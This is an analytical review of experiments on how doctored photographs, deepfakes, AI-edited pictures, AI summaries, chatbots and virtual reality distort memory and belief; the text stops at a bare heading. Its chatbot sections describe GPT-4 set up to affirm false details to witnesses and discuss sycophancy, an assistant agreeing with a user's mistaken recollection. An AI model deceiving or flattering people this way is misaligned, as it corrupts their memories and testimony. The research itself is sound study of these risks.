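Wade, Green and Nash (2010), in *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?*, tested whether people would falsely accuse someone else. Sixty people did a similar gambling task, each beside a partner who was secretly working with the researchers. The researchers later told them that their partner had cheated. Some participants saw a doctored video of the cheating, some were only told that a video existed, and the rest heard nothing about a video. The researchers asked everyone to sign a statement, but only if they had seen the cheating themselves, and warned that the statement could lead to disciplinary action.

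Nearly 40% of those who saw the video signed, and another 10% signed when asked again, according to Medical Xpress' *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts* (2009). Among those who had only heard about the video, 10% signed, as did about 5% of those who had heard only the accusation. The paper's abstract reports a smaller difference, with viewers three times as likely to sign as the others.

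Hearing that a video exists is itself evidence of cheating, so the low rate in that group shows that people needed to see the footage. Seeing it gave them both stronger proof and a ready-made image of the act, and this experiment can't show which mattered more. Participants were busy with their own questions and may not have watched their partner at all, so many probably had no memory for the video to contradict. Some may have signed because they were sure of the partner's guilt, without remembering any cheating. The University of Warwick therefore overstated the result when it announced that almost half of the viewers had believed the video over what they had actually seen.

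### Altered news photographs

Most people's knowledge of public events comes from pictures. In 2007 Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Elizabeth Loftus showed 299 people in Italy either genuine or altered photographs of well-known events, according to *Elizabeth Loftus and Memory* (2007) in the student newspaper New University. One event was the Tiananmen Square protest in Beijing. Another was a peaceful protest in Rome, and the researchers added signs of unrest to the photograph of it. People who saw the altered Rome photograph described the protest as more violent, with more damage, more injuries and even deaths, and they were less eager to join similar protests in future.

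This experiment is better controlled than the balloon-ride study because it compares doctored photographs with genuine ones. Its results are harder to interpret, though, because someone who has just seen a picture of unrest in Rome can answer a question about violence from the picture, without remembering anything about the day.

In 2013 Steven Frenda and colleagues invented whole political events. One picture showed President Obama shaking hands with Iran's former president. Another showed President George W. Bush on holiday with a baseball star after Hurricane Katrina. Nearly half of the participants said they remembered the event, and they were more likely to if it suited their politics. But as Nash points out, nothing in the Bush picture dated it to the hurricane. The caption supplied that damaging detail. Everyone saw a picture with the invented event, so the study can't show how many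 would have remembered it from the caption alone. Frenda said in *How fake images change our memory and behaviour* (2012) that researchers did not yet have evidence that such images could change someone's mind on political issues, though he thought they probably could.

### Fakes that should convince nobody

If pictures work only as proof, an obvious fake should have no effect. Nash tested this in three experiments with British adults. The first used a photograph of the 2012 Olympic torch relay and a copy to which an artist had added protesters and riot police. One group saw the genuine photograph, another saw the altered one, and a third saw the altered one with a notice saying it had been Photoshopped. The other two experiments used the 2011 royal wedding and replaced the notice with a deliberately clumsy fake, which had figures of the wrong size and colour and a police motorcycle with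 no front wheel. Nash made this fake even clumsier for the last experiment. After seeing a photograph, participants estimated how many of every thousand spectators had come to protest.

| Median estimate of protesters per 1,000 spectators | Genuine photograph | Convincing fake | Obvious fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch relay (obvious fake carried a notice) | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Royal wedding (clumsy fake) | 3 | 11 | 10 |
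| Royal wedding (clumsier fake) | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The obvious fakes raised estimates in all three experiments, though in the last one the median stayed at 10 and the rise came from more people giving high figures. Overall, convincing fakes raised estimates by 0.70 standard deviations and obvious ones by 0.50. The 95% confidence interval for the difference just reached zero, which supports Nash's conclusion that making a fake obvious did not reliably weaken it. But the obvious fakes had the smaller effect in every experiment, so they are probably somewhat weaker.

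Nash suggests that a picture with a flaw as obvious as a motorcycle with no front wheel can still sway people because it makes the idea of protesters familiar, or because it reminds them of scenes from other protests, which they then attach to this event. Another possibility is that people distrust only part of the picture. A notice that an image has been altered doesn't identify which part, and someone who spots a badly pasted policeman may still assume that the placards are real.

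Nash's results are narrower than those from Rome. The fakes mainly affected estimates of the number of protesters, which the picture showed, and to a lesser extent estimates of the number of arrests. They had no clear effect on how people felt about the wedding or whether they would attend a similar event. Because Nash asked for estimates rather than recollections, the experiments show that an obvious fake can shift a belief about a detail, but not that it can plant a memory.

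### How much realism matters

Proof and imagination both seem to matter, and their relative importance probably depends on how much reason people have to reject the suggestion. If you can't remember saluting two days ago, you probably didn't, and only good evidence will convince you otherwise. Forgetting a prank from first grade is much less telling, so a modestly credible story is enough, but you need material to help you imagine the event. Hardly anyone knows how many protesters stood along the route of the torch relay, so even a poor picture can shift people's guesses. No single experiment has tested this account across all three situations, but it would explain why proof mattered more than imagination in the action videos and why just a class photograph had such a large effect in the Slime study.

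On this view, realism matters less than people assume. All three videos in the test by Nash and colleagues looked real, and two contained no faked footage. The one with the large effect differed in what it implied about the person watching. The balloon pictures were small and in black and white, and a few lines of text worked at least as well. Murphy and colleagues later found that deepfakes of film remakes were no more effective than written descriptions.

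Realism probably still matters up to a point. None of these experiments compared crude and polished fakes of someone's own past, but a clumsy video of a participant saluting would surely have made people suspicious. Once a fake is believable, there is little sign that extra polish helps. The researchers had more trouble getting the right material than making the fakes realistic, because they needed relatives to hand over family albums, parents to find the class photograph, and participants to sit in front of a camera.

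## AI-edited pictures, deepfakes, chatbots and summaries

Generative AI removes most of that work. A phone app can add a person to a family photograph in seconds, and a chatbot can write a different false story for each member of the family. But fakes that are easier to make aren't necessarily more persuasive, and the first experiments with AI material had different results for pictures, video and conversation.

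### Edited pictures and the videos made from them

Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran the main experiment on AI-edited pictures. They recruited 200 people in the United States, aged 20 to 73, and told them they would give feedback on a photo filter. Participants first had two minutes to flip through 24 pictures, about five seconds each. These included politicians shaking hands, a wedding, views from a trip and a portrait of an astronaut. After playing Pac-Man for two minutes, they saw a second set of visuals, labelled as AI-enhanced.

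In this second round, one group saw the same 24 pictures again. For another group, the researchers had changed 12 of the pictures with Photoshop's AI tools, for example by adding a military vehicle, altering the time of day or changing a woman's expression. For the other two groups, the researchers used a video generator to turn all 24 pictures into five-second clips, using the original pictures for one group and the edited set for the other.

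Participants then answered a question about each original picture, such as whether they remembered a military presence in it. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure. A copy of the picture, with the relevant part hidden, showed them which one the question was about. These are the results for the 12 pictures that the researchers edited for two of the groups:

| Second viewing | Wrong answers | Unsure | Right answers | Confidence in wrong answers (1 to 7) |
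|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pictures | 18.9% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 4.5 |
| Videos of unedited pictures | 23.7% | 18.2% | 58.2% | 4.4 |
| Edited pictures | 31.4% | 14.7% | 53.9% | 5.0 |
| Videos of edited pictures | 38.7% | 17.5% | 43.8% | 5.4 |

The edits misled people. Those who saw edited stills got about 3.8 of the 12 questions wrong, and those who saw videos of the edited pictures got 4.6 wrong, compared with 2.3 for those who saw the originals twice. The groups did about equally well on the 12 pictures that nobody edited, so the difference doesn't come from one group having worse memories.

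It is less clear how much the movement added. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report no statistically reliable difference in wrong answers between people who saw the edited stills and people who saw videos made from them. But the video group gave reliably fewer right answers, so the videos probably harmed memory somewhat more. That could be because moving pictures are more vivid, or because a program that animates a still has to invent what happens next, so each clip also contained material that was in neither the original picture nor the edited one.

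Edits to people produced the most wrong answers, 45% among those who saw videos of edited pictures. Edits to the surroundings, such as the time of day, produced the largest proportional rise, from 10% in the first group to 33%. (The paper describes this as a 2.2-fold increase, but its own percentages work out at 3.5.) The sunshine added to the lawn in the birthday clip was this sort of edit. But the paper describes only three edits of each kind, so one unusually confusing picture could account for much of the pattern.

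The comparison group makes the edits look somewhat more harmful than they were, because people in that group saw every original twice, and a second look helps people remember. If they had seen nothing in the second round, they would probably have made more mistakes, and the gap between the groups would have been smaller.

The questions also can't show what happened to anyone's memory. Participants saw each picture for only five seconds, so many will have missed the details that the researchers later asked about. Like the viewers who never noticed the stop sign, they could rely only on the later version. Others may have remembered a street both with and without a military vehicle but mixed up which version came first. The "unsure" option should have prevented some guesses. People chose it about as often after edited stills as after originals, so the edits mostly led them to answer wrongly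 rather than making them unsure.

The whole sequence took minutes. People accept misinformation more readily after a long delay, so an edited picture could have a larger effect on someone who returns to it years later. But participants saw strangers' pictures and knew nothing about the wedding except what they had seen on the screen, while the mother who filmed her son's party could compare the clip with her own experience of the whole afternoon. An edit to a picture from a person's own life may therefore have less effect, at least while the memory is fresh. Unlike the mother, participants also did not edit the pictures themselves.

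They also conclude that labels are not enough, since the edits misled people despite the "AI-enhanced" label. But every group saw the label, including the group with unedited pictures, so the experiment can't show whether the label reduced the effect. Many people would also take "enhanced" to mean sharper or brighter, and wouldn't expect a new vehicle in the street.

Participants' familiarity with AI filters and their distrust of official information had no reliable relationship with how many mistakes they made. Younger people made slightly more mistakes, about one extra wrong answer for a 30-year difference in age.

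### Deepfakes compared with text

Deepfakes can show a recognisable person moving and speaking, but in two experiments with 682 people, Gillian Murphy and Emma Flynn found in 2022 that they did not consistently produce more false memories than text alone. Participants saw invented news stories as text, as text with a photograph, or as text with a deepfake. They found the deepfakes convincing, and some reported remembering the events.

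Murphy and colleagues got a similar result with their invented film remakes. Each participant learned about four real remakes and two invented ones, such as a version of *The Matrix* with Will Smith or of *The Shining* with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. All six came with a two-sentence description, and three also came with a short clip, which was a deepfake if the film was invented. The clips had no reliable effect beyond that of the text.

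Some participants may have been remembering real encounters with the fakes. The clips came from YouTube and Reddit, where fans had posted them, so a person could have heard about Will Smith as Neo before the experiment. This would raise the measured rate of false memories for both text and video, and make a difference between them harder to detect.

In 2025 Murphy's group tested 443 people with homemade political deepfakes, and video again did not consistently do better than text.

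These results resemble those for the balloon photographs. Telling people that a remake exists already gives them the main reason to believe it, and anyone who knows the actor can picture the scene without help, so the video may add little. But if people distrusted the text, for instance because it came from a stranger online, a video might supply the proof that the text lacked, as it did in the experiments on recent actions.

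*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) found only 22 studies up to April 2024 that tested how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behaviour, or what influences those effects. Many of them didn't compare deepfakes with text or any other format, so they can't show whether the video mattered. The reviewers judged the evidence for any unique power of deepfakes inconclusive. Murphy is one of the reviewers, and her group ran all the deepfake memory experiments described here, so it would be useful for another laboratory to repeat them. An inconsistent difference between the two formats also doesn't prove that they are equal, since samples of this size could easily miss a small advantage for video.

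### Reputations and votes

Fake video does seem to work better than text for making someone look bad. In a larger experiment in 2025, with 2,085 people, the communication researcher Viorela Dan found that fake videos damaged reputations but text did not.

This is compatible with the memory results. Suppose a fake shows a politician insulting nurses. You need only the gist to say whether you remember the insult, and a sentence can give you that as well as a video can. Your feelings about the politician may depend more on the sneer and the tone of voice, which only the video gives you. You may also dislike the politician more after watching a clip you don't quite believe, or forget the clip and keep the bad impression. A loyal supporter may accept that the politician said it without thinking any less of them.

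The measures also differ in sensitivity. A memory question usually offers a few answers, so someone who goes from doubtful to half-convinced may still choose the same one. A shift of that size can show up when people rate a politician on a scale.

However, we can't conclude that the choice of measure explains the difference, because the experiments used different fakes and different audiences, and not every attitude study agrees with Dan's. In 2022 Michael Hameleers and colleagues gave people in the Netherlands a false political message either as text or as a deepfake, and found the deepfake no more persuasive than the text. We would learn more by asking the same people in one experiment both what they remembered and what they thought of the person shown.

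A worse opinion of a politician also doesn't necessarily change how someone votes. In an experiment published by Tom Dobber and colleagues in 2020, people who watched a deepfake of a Dutch politician thought less of him afterwards, but on average their opinion of his party stayed about the same. Opinion of the party matters in the Netherlands because parties win seats according to their share of the vote.

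There is little research on how misinformation affects behaviour of any kind. Ching and colleagues cite one experiment in which false stories about COVID-19 had a small effect on what people intended to do, and another in which they had none. This evidence is too limited for a precise estimate, but nothing in it suggests that one deepfake would change many votes. A fake could still matter in a close election, or if people saw it too late for anyone to correct it.

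Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, report that realistic AI video also disrupts people's confidence in authentic videos. Someone who no longer trusts any footage is harder to fool with a fake, but a real recording is also less likely to correct their mistaken beliefs.

### Summaries with a mistake in them

If text can mislead people as effectively as video, AI tools that only write deserve as much attention as those that make pictures. Many people now read AI summaries of meetings they attended, and police officers in several American states use software to draft reports from body-camera audio. The people who read these texts often witnessed the events, and may read the texts just before they have to say what happened.

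Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested how a mistake in an AI summary affects a witness's memory. Participants watched an animated clip in which a red car approaches a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign, turns and hits a pedestrian. One or two days later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, and then took a memory test with two possible answers to each question.

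According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), 83.6% of people who read a correct summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Participants' trust in AI, their familiarity with it, and their belief about whether a person or an AI had written the summary made no difference.

The experiment updates a classic 1978 study in which Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed people slides of a car accident and then misled some of them about whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign. Sim and colleagues' result is good evidence that the misinformation effect also occurs with AI-written text, as most psychologists would have expected.

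The gap of 39 percentage points is large partly because the correct summary named the right sign shortly before the test, so even people who had missed the sign in the clip could answer correctly. A group that read no summary would probably have scored between the two groups.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), an essay about the experiment, argues that people had not forgotten the clip but had replaced one detail with what they read, since 96.6% correctly remembered whether it was day or night. But people notice that without trying, and could still easily have missed a road sign in a 25-second clip in which a car hits someone.

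As in the earlier stop-sign example, the scores can't show whether people's memories changed. Suppose that out of every 100 viewers, 28 remember the sign, 39 go by the summary and 33 guess. After a correct summary, the first two groups and half of the guessers answer correctly, which makes about 84. After a misleading summary, only the 28 and half of the guessers do, which makes about 45. These are almost exactly the scores that Sim and colleagues found, yet in this example nobody's memory of the sign has changed. Some of the real participants probably did come to picture the wrong sign, but a test with two choices can't show how many. A wrong answer is still a problem for a police officer who needs an accurate statement, whether or not the witness's memory has changed.

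The researchers had put the wrong sign into the summaries deliberately, so to find out what mistakes AI systems make on their own, they also had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, write 20 summaries of the clips. All 20 contained mistakes, and 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The 20 summaries left out about half of the central details on average. One stated that the pedestrian never entered the road.

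These mistakes are more serious than a wrong road sign, but they may distort a witness's memory less. Someone who saw a car hit a person is unlikely to forget it because a summary leaves it out. She would more likely decide that the summary is bad and trust the rest of it less. Small, plausible errors are more dangerous to memory, for the same reason that people accept modest photo edits more easily than drastic ones. The error rate is also a poor predictor of how often other systems make mistakes, because it comes from one prompt and two short clips, and models change quickly.

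### A chatbot that interviews witnesses

A reader usually sees a mistake in a summary once, but a chatbot can return to a mistake during a conversation and respond to the person's doubts about it. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, 2024) compared such a conversation with a written survey.

Two hundred people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery at a shop. A quarter of them then took the memory test without an interview. Another quarter first filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of the five asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. The remaining participants got the same questions from what the researchers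 described as an AI police chatbot. For half of these people, the chatbot moved on to the next question after each answer. For the other half, the language model GPT-4 commented on their answers.

In the memory test, participants rated statements about the video on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards yes on one of the five false details. They repeated the test a week later.

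| Interview after the video | False details accepted on the same day | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is a share of answers, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of users. People who talked to the commenting chatbot accepted an average of 1.8 of the five false details, compared with 1.1 for those who took the survey and 0.5 for those who had no interview.

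The chat window itself seems to have had little effect, since the results from the chatbot that only asked questions did not differ reliably from the survey's on the same day. The effect came from the comments, which the researchers had designed to mislead. They instructed GPT-4 to reply that wrong answers about the false details fitted the evidence, and often to add details. If people contradicted a false detail, GPT-4 was to reply with phrases such as "not consistent with what most people said".

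In one exchange, the chatbot asked whether a customer had got down on the ground when threatened by the robber with the tattoo. No robber had a tattoo, and the participant said they weren't sure there was a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this answer didn't match the records, but that the tattoo might have been hard to notice. In the memory test, the participant reported seeing a tattoo.

This person may now have pictured a tattoo, or may have simply deferred to the police system, which had just told them that the records showed one. A reasonable person might trust records over a brief look at silent footage. As in the mall experiments, the researchers passed on a lie through a source that people had reason to trust. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can do if someone sets it up to lie about evidence, but not how often an ordinary assistant would mislead a witness.

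After a week, the commenting chatbot still had the highest rate, but its lead over the survey had shrunk from about 15 percentage points to 8. Its own rate hadn't fallen, but most of the others had risen, and the rate among people with no interview had nearly doubled. One likely reason is that the first memory test also asked about the false details. Someone who read a question about a tattoo on the first day might remember the tattoo a week later but forget that it came from the question.

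Chan and colleagues also report that the commenting chatbot doubled people's confidence in their false memories, but this figure is misleading. On their scale, any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1. The average for people who had no interview was 0.48, which is possible only if people with no false memories counted as zero. The average therefore rises when more people have a false memory, even if nobody becomes more confident.

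### False details in an ordinary chat

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested a subtler method than the police chatbot's open contradiction. In the study, 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI summary of the article, others discussed it with a chatbot, and the rest did neither. Both the summary and the chatbot came in an honest version and one that mixed false details with true ones. Everyone then answered 15 questions about the article's contents, five of them about false details.

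People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and the fewest true ones. According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories. But Hedrih's (2026) article on the research, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this smaller increase could have been due to chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Sim and colleagues later found a large effect for summaries with a single wrong detail.

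The misleading chatbot also made people less confident in their memories, including the correct ones. The edited pictures, by contrast, made people more confident in their mistakes. Perhaps the chatbot participants noticed that parts of the conversation didn't fit the article, and then doubted everything without being able to tell which details to reject.

### What conversation adds

Chatbots may implant more false memories than summaries partly because they repeat the false details. A person who discusses an article with a chatbot may see a false detail in a question, again in a comment on her answer, and a third time when she asks about it, while a person who reads a summary may see it only once. Neither experiment matched the number of exposures across the two formats, so we can't say how much of the difference would remain if they had. Varied repetition had the strongest effect in the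 burglary-film experiment, and a conversation provides that variety without anyone planning it.

Questions also direct attention away from the false detail. If you have to decide whether the customer lay down, you may not consider whether the robber had a tattoo. A summary that states "one robber had a tattoo" is easier to object to.

Confirmation probably matters more. When someone guesses "yes" and is then praised for a correct answer, the guess seems to have been right. Earlier studies of human interviewers found the same effect when the interviewer confirmed details that witnesses had made up. Chan and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users. An assistant can have some of this effect without being instructed to deceive. If a man mistakenly says that his brother was at a party, an agreeable assistant may reply that it must have been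 lovely to have him there.

People can also lose track of who contributed what in a conversation with a chatbot. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote them out, sometimes alone and sometimes with AI help. When researchers later asked them which work they had done with AI, they often misremembered. Similarly, someone who works out with a chatbot what "must have" happened on a holiday may mistake its suggestions for her own memories.

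The experiments provide the least evidence about the effect of tailoring a chatbot to each person. GPT-4 responded to what participants had just typed, but it had no information about their families, their past or which suggestions they tended to accept. A chatbot that used personal details, as the childhood studies did, might be more effective at implanting false memories. But it might also make more mistakes that people could catch, since they know far more about their own lives than about a robbery they watched for two and a half minutes.

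Individual differences are a poor guide to who is most at risk. In the robbery experiment, people who were less used to chatbots accepted more false details, but so did people who were more familiar with AI in general. Chan and colleagues offer an explanation, but they tested more than a dozen factors at once, so some were likely to look important by chance.

The MIT Media Lab's picture and chatbot experiments don't support its claim that AI systems have "an unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory", because none of them compared a chatbot with a human interviewer who used the same tricks. In the closest comparison that Chan and colleagues cite, a social robot that gave people wrong information before a memory test influenced them about as much as humans did. However, one system can now hold millions of such conversations at once, at almost no cost, and keep talking to the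 same person for years.

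## Virtual reality and videos of oneself

Someone who has talked to a chatbot or looked at an edited photograph can later remember sitting at a screen, but a virtual reality (VR) headset removes part of that reminder. It shows each eye a slightly different picture and shifts the view as the head turns, so the wearer sees a place with depth on every side and may feel a sense of presence in it. Afterwards she may remember where the door was, turning to look at it, and the view from where she stood. Such details are usual in memories of real events but not in memories of photographs and films. If people use them to judge where a memory came from, as the source-monitoring account holds, they could mistake a memory of a VR scene for a memory of a real event.

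Wearing a headset also gives people clues that can help them avoid mistaking a virtual event for a real one. They can remember putting the headset on and feel it press against their face. The graphics may look crude, and when they reach for a virtual cup, their hand touches nothing.

### How real a virtual height feels

*The reality of virtual reality* (Schöne, Kisker and colleagues, 2023) compared a virtual experience with the real one. Twenty-five people rode 33 metres into the air in the basket of a fire engine. Another 24 watched a 3D film shot from the basket, using a headset, while standing in a replica basket with an unsteady floor and artificial wind. A further 25 had the same set-up but watched the film on a large flat screen.

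Brain activity and heart rhythms linked to alertness and anxiety were almost the same for people in the fire engine and people wearing the headset, but different for people in front of the flat screen. But brain activity linked to touch and movement differed between all three groups.

People therefore seem to react to a convincing virtual scene much as they would to a real one, at least while they are in it. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences. It also didn't test memory, and people whose hearts raced in the headset may still know a week later that they never left the ground.

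### Telling virtual objects from real ones

Rubo, Messerli and Munsch (2021), in *The human source memory system struggles to distinguish virtual reality and reality*, tested memory using 30 toy animals and a computer model of each. Nineteen people saw the animals on a real table, in a headset that showed a copy of the table and the room, or on a monitor. Each round used two of these settings, with half the animals in each. People saw each animal for five seconds, knowing they would have to say where they had seen it, and took the test straight after the round.

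| Settings in the round | Animals assigned to the wrong setting |
|---|---|
| VR and monitor | 25.6% |
| VR and reality | 16.6% |
| Monitor and reality | 10.8% |

Someone who guessed every time would be wrong on half of the animals. If people guessed only when they couldn't remember, they remembered the setting for about two-thirds of the animals in rounds with VR and reality, and for just over three-quarters in rounds with the monitor and reality. So the headset made it harder than the monitor did to pick out what was real, but people confused VR with the monitor more often than with reality.

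They also made the mistake about equally in both directions, taking 17.5% of the virtual animals for real and 15.8% of the real ones for virtual. If virtual memories were especially likely to feel like real experiences, we would expect people to mistake virtual animals for real ones more often than the reverse. More worryingly, among the answers people were surest of, those about animals seen in VR were wrong most often.

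In some rounds people could pick the animals up, using a controller in VR and their hands in reality. Being able to do so made no clear difference to their accuracy, which is weak evidence against the idea that bodily action makes a virtual memory seem real. However, the controller gave them no feeling of holding the animal, and the pandemic ended the study before it reached its planned size.

The error rates themselves wouldn't carry over to ordinary life. All 30 animals appeared in each of the six rounds, so a person might correctly remember seeing the lion in VR but be thinking of an earlier round. Few people see exact copies of the same objects in a real room and a virtual one, which should make confusion rarer outside the laboratory. But people also rarely try to memorise where they saw something, and they may need to recall it months later.

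In *Was it Real or Virtual?*, Bonnail, Frommel and colleagues (2024) also found confusion between VR and reality in a study of 29 people using more recent equipment. Participants recognised some virtual memories by their poor graphics, and relied on assumptions about what a headset could show. Both will become less useful as graphics improve. But in *VR Side-Effects*, Cheymol and Lopes (2025) reviewed earlier work and reported that a stronger feeling of presence did not seem to make the confusion worse.

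*Investigating Search Among Physical and Virtual Objects Under Different Lighting Conditions* (2025) reports another experiment, in which 48 people searched among real and virtual objects, then sorted a list of objects into real, virtual, both or absent. They were right more often about objects that had been only virtual than about those that had been only real. The researchers suggest that the virtual scene drew attention away from the physical room. If so, some errors in experiments like these happen because people barely noticed the real object, rather than because they remember a virtual one as real.

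### A fire extinguisher in the wrong place

Cheymol and Lopes studied what happens when people aren't expecting a memory test. They had 24 people spend four minutes looking for plastic balls in a meeting room full of everyday objects. One group then repeated the task for four minutes in a virtual copy of the room, where the researchers had moved six objects, added six and altered eight. The other group played a jigsaw game in the headset. Everyone then left and answered questions about the real room.

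People who had been in the altered copy tended to place the fire extinguisher and a cup closer to their virtual positions than the jigsaw players did, but there was no such effect for the other four moved objects. The copy had no reliable effect on memory for colours and shapes, or for whether a box was open or a light was on. It also did not reliably make people remember objects that existed only in VR. Five people who had been in the copy wrongly remembered a backpack, compared with one jigsaw player, but three jigsaw players wrongly remembered a coat rack, compared with nobody who had been in the copy.

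A shift for two objects out of six, among 24 people, is weak evidence. The paper also gives identical average distances for the extinguisher and the cup, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error, although a separate count of guesses near each position also shows a shift for the same two objects. The result may have little to do with immersion, because people had seen the extinguisher most recently in its virtual position, and nobody tested whether photographs of the altered room would have misled them just as much. Even so, such a mistake could matter, because a person who looks for the extinguisher on the wrong wall during a fire loses time.

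### Brain recordings of virtual memories

If memories of VR were unusually like memories of real events, people might remember what they saw in VR better than what they saw on a screen. Some past experiments found better memory after VR, others found no difference, and a few found better memory after the screen.

A group at Osnabrück University in Germany has looked for differences in how people remember, even when they remember equally well. It distinguishes familiarity, a vague sense of having encountered something before, from recollection, which includes remembering the circumstances. Both leave traces in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

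In *Engrams Formed in Virtual Reality Exhibit Reduced Familiarity Upon Retrieval*, Kisker, Soethe and colleagues (2025) showed 31 people 100 objects in a headset and another 100 on a screen, and asked them to judge whether each would fit in a shoebox. In a surprise test, the participants recognised objects from the two settings equally well. Their EEGs suggested that they relied less on familiarity, and relatively more on recollection, for the objects from VR.

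However, everyone took that test on an ordinary screen, which resembled the non-VR setting more than the VR one. *Beyond Context‐Transfer Effects* (Kisker, Soethe and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 new people inside a headset, and familiarity and recollection contributed about equally to both kinds of memory. A third experiment, *Electrophysiological correlates of contextual retrieval following virtual reality and desktop-based encoding* (Kisker, Sagehorn and Gruber, October 2026), tested 31 people on a screen again. They were no better at recognising objects from VR than objects from the desktop, or at remembering where they had seen them, and a direct comparison of the EEGs did not establish a difference between the settings.

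These recordings give little support to the idea that a headset by itself leaves a special kind of memory. But they are a weak test of the worry about immersion, because participants sat at a plain grey table and saw each object for a second and a half, which gave them far less to remember than a city street they could walk down. None of the three experiments included real objects, so they can't show whether people remember VR the way they remember real experiences.

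### From a misplaced object to an invented event

Confusing where you saw something is a much smaller error than believing in an event that never happened. Someone who thinks the toy lion stood on the real table still knows she spent the afternoon in a laboratory looking at toy animals. To believe she once went on safari, she would have to overlook the laboratory and the headset, and accept a trip that fits nothing else she knows about her life.

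The best-known attempt to use VR to produce a false memory of a whole event involved children, who are more suggestible than adults and know less about their own past. In 2009 Kathryn Segovia and Jeremy Bailenson tested 55 preschool and elementary-school children on events such as swimming with whales. Some children watched a virtual version of themselves take part in the event, some watched a virtual version of another child, some imagined the event, and the rest did nothing. The researchers questioned the children beforehand, immediately afterwards and about five days later.

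Preschool children were equally likely to report false memories in all four groups. Among the older children, those who had imagined the event or watched themselves had significantly more false memories than those who had done nothing. The researchers report no such increase for those who had watched another child.

The preschool children who saw themselves in VR were no more likely to have false memories than those who had only waited. VR did have an effect on the older children, but simply imagining the event had a significant effect on them too. Later papers tend to misdescribe these results. Cheymol and Lopes, and Bonnail, Tseng and colleagues (2023) in *Memory Manipulations in Extended Reality*, cite the experiment as evidence that VR can give preschool children false memories.

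Each of the eight combinations of age and condition had only about seven children. After a correction for the uneven spread of the results, the difference between older children who watched themselves and those who did nothing was still significant on the first day but fell just short of significance five days later.

The children also only watched the swimming, so the experiment tested something closer to a three-dimensional home video than to an event in which they took part. Segovia and Bailenson propose that people take in more detail when material concerns themselves, which makes the memory more like one of a real event (quoted in Business Process Management Virtual Environments' *Virtually True*, a blog review of the paper). The children may instead have taken the sight of themselves as proof, as adults seemed to in the experiments with doctored videos.

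### Altering an event before, during and after

Most of these experiments show people something new. A headset could also interfere with their memory of a real event, and Bonnail, Tseng and colleagues classify the ways this could happen by when the interference occurs. Their classification includes augmented reality, in which glasses or a headset add images to the real world or hide parts of it.

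During an event, such a device could steer a person's attention so that she remembers some parts better than others. Just before she would recall the event, it could hide a reminder and so help her forget. Later, revisiting the event through an altered VR recording could distort her memory of it. The sunny birthday clip is a simple version of this last method, and with a headset the mother could feel as if she were standing on the bright lawn.

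The scheme comes from workshops in which 12 memory and VR researchers invented 48 scenarios, so it describes possible uses and doesn't measure effects. Of the 22 scenarios the researchers discussed in depth, 13 had a helpful purpose and nine a harmful one. Some experimental evidence supports the danger of altered recordings. Bonnail, Tseng and colleagues cite work by Cuperus and colleagues, who found that changing a VR replay could alter people's memory of a sports performance and how competent they felt.

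### Sora and the people who watched themselves

Few people have a 3D recording of their own past, but anyone with a phone can now appear in a video of something they never did. OpenAI's Sora app made this popular in late 2025. Users recorded themselves reading out a few numbers and turning their head, and could then put a realistic copy of themselves into any scene they described. The app had a million downloads within five days. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), OpenAI said in March 2026 that it would close Sora to focus its staff and computing power on other work. The app and website shut down on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

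That month Requarth (2026), a neuroscientist writing in the online magazine Longreads, described two users whose Sora videos had begun to feel a little like memories. Andrew Deutsch made a clip of himself climbing Mount Rushmore and watched it several times. A few weeks later, while getting his dog ready for a walk, he briefly had a faint sense of remembering the climb. Elena Piech could picture the layout of a futuristic city from one of her clips as if she had been there, which she couldn't do with the set of the television series *Friends*. After watching a clip of the two of them jet-skiing in New York, she felt slightly as though they had spent time together.

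These are anecdotes from two people who know each other and both work with immersive media. They may be unusually alert to such impressions, or unusually good at picturing places. At most they had a trace of recollection, and neither believed the events had happened. Requarth suggests that the clips engaged brain systems for space and social contact, but nobody recorded Piech's or Deutsch's brain activity.

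Clips of more ordinary scenes may carry a greater risk. Piech was most unsettled by videos set in her own flat, whose appearance Sora seems to have guessed from the background of her first recording. She thought the result was "65 percent there", with the television in the right place and the walls roughly the right colour. Loftus told Requarth that people would easily reject a picture of themselves in a Siberian prison, but an evening at home is much harder to rule out.

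Loftus also described how photographs had affected one of her own memories. When she was in high school, her family's house burned down in a large fire in Los Angeles, and a magazine published photographs. She has looked at them so often that she now remembers little of the fire beyond what they show. Her example involves a real event and real pictures, but it suggests that rewatching a video for years might have a similar effect.

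### Forgetting what AI made

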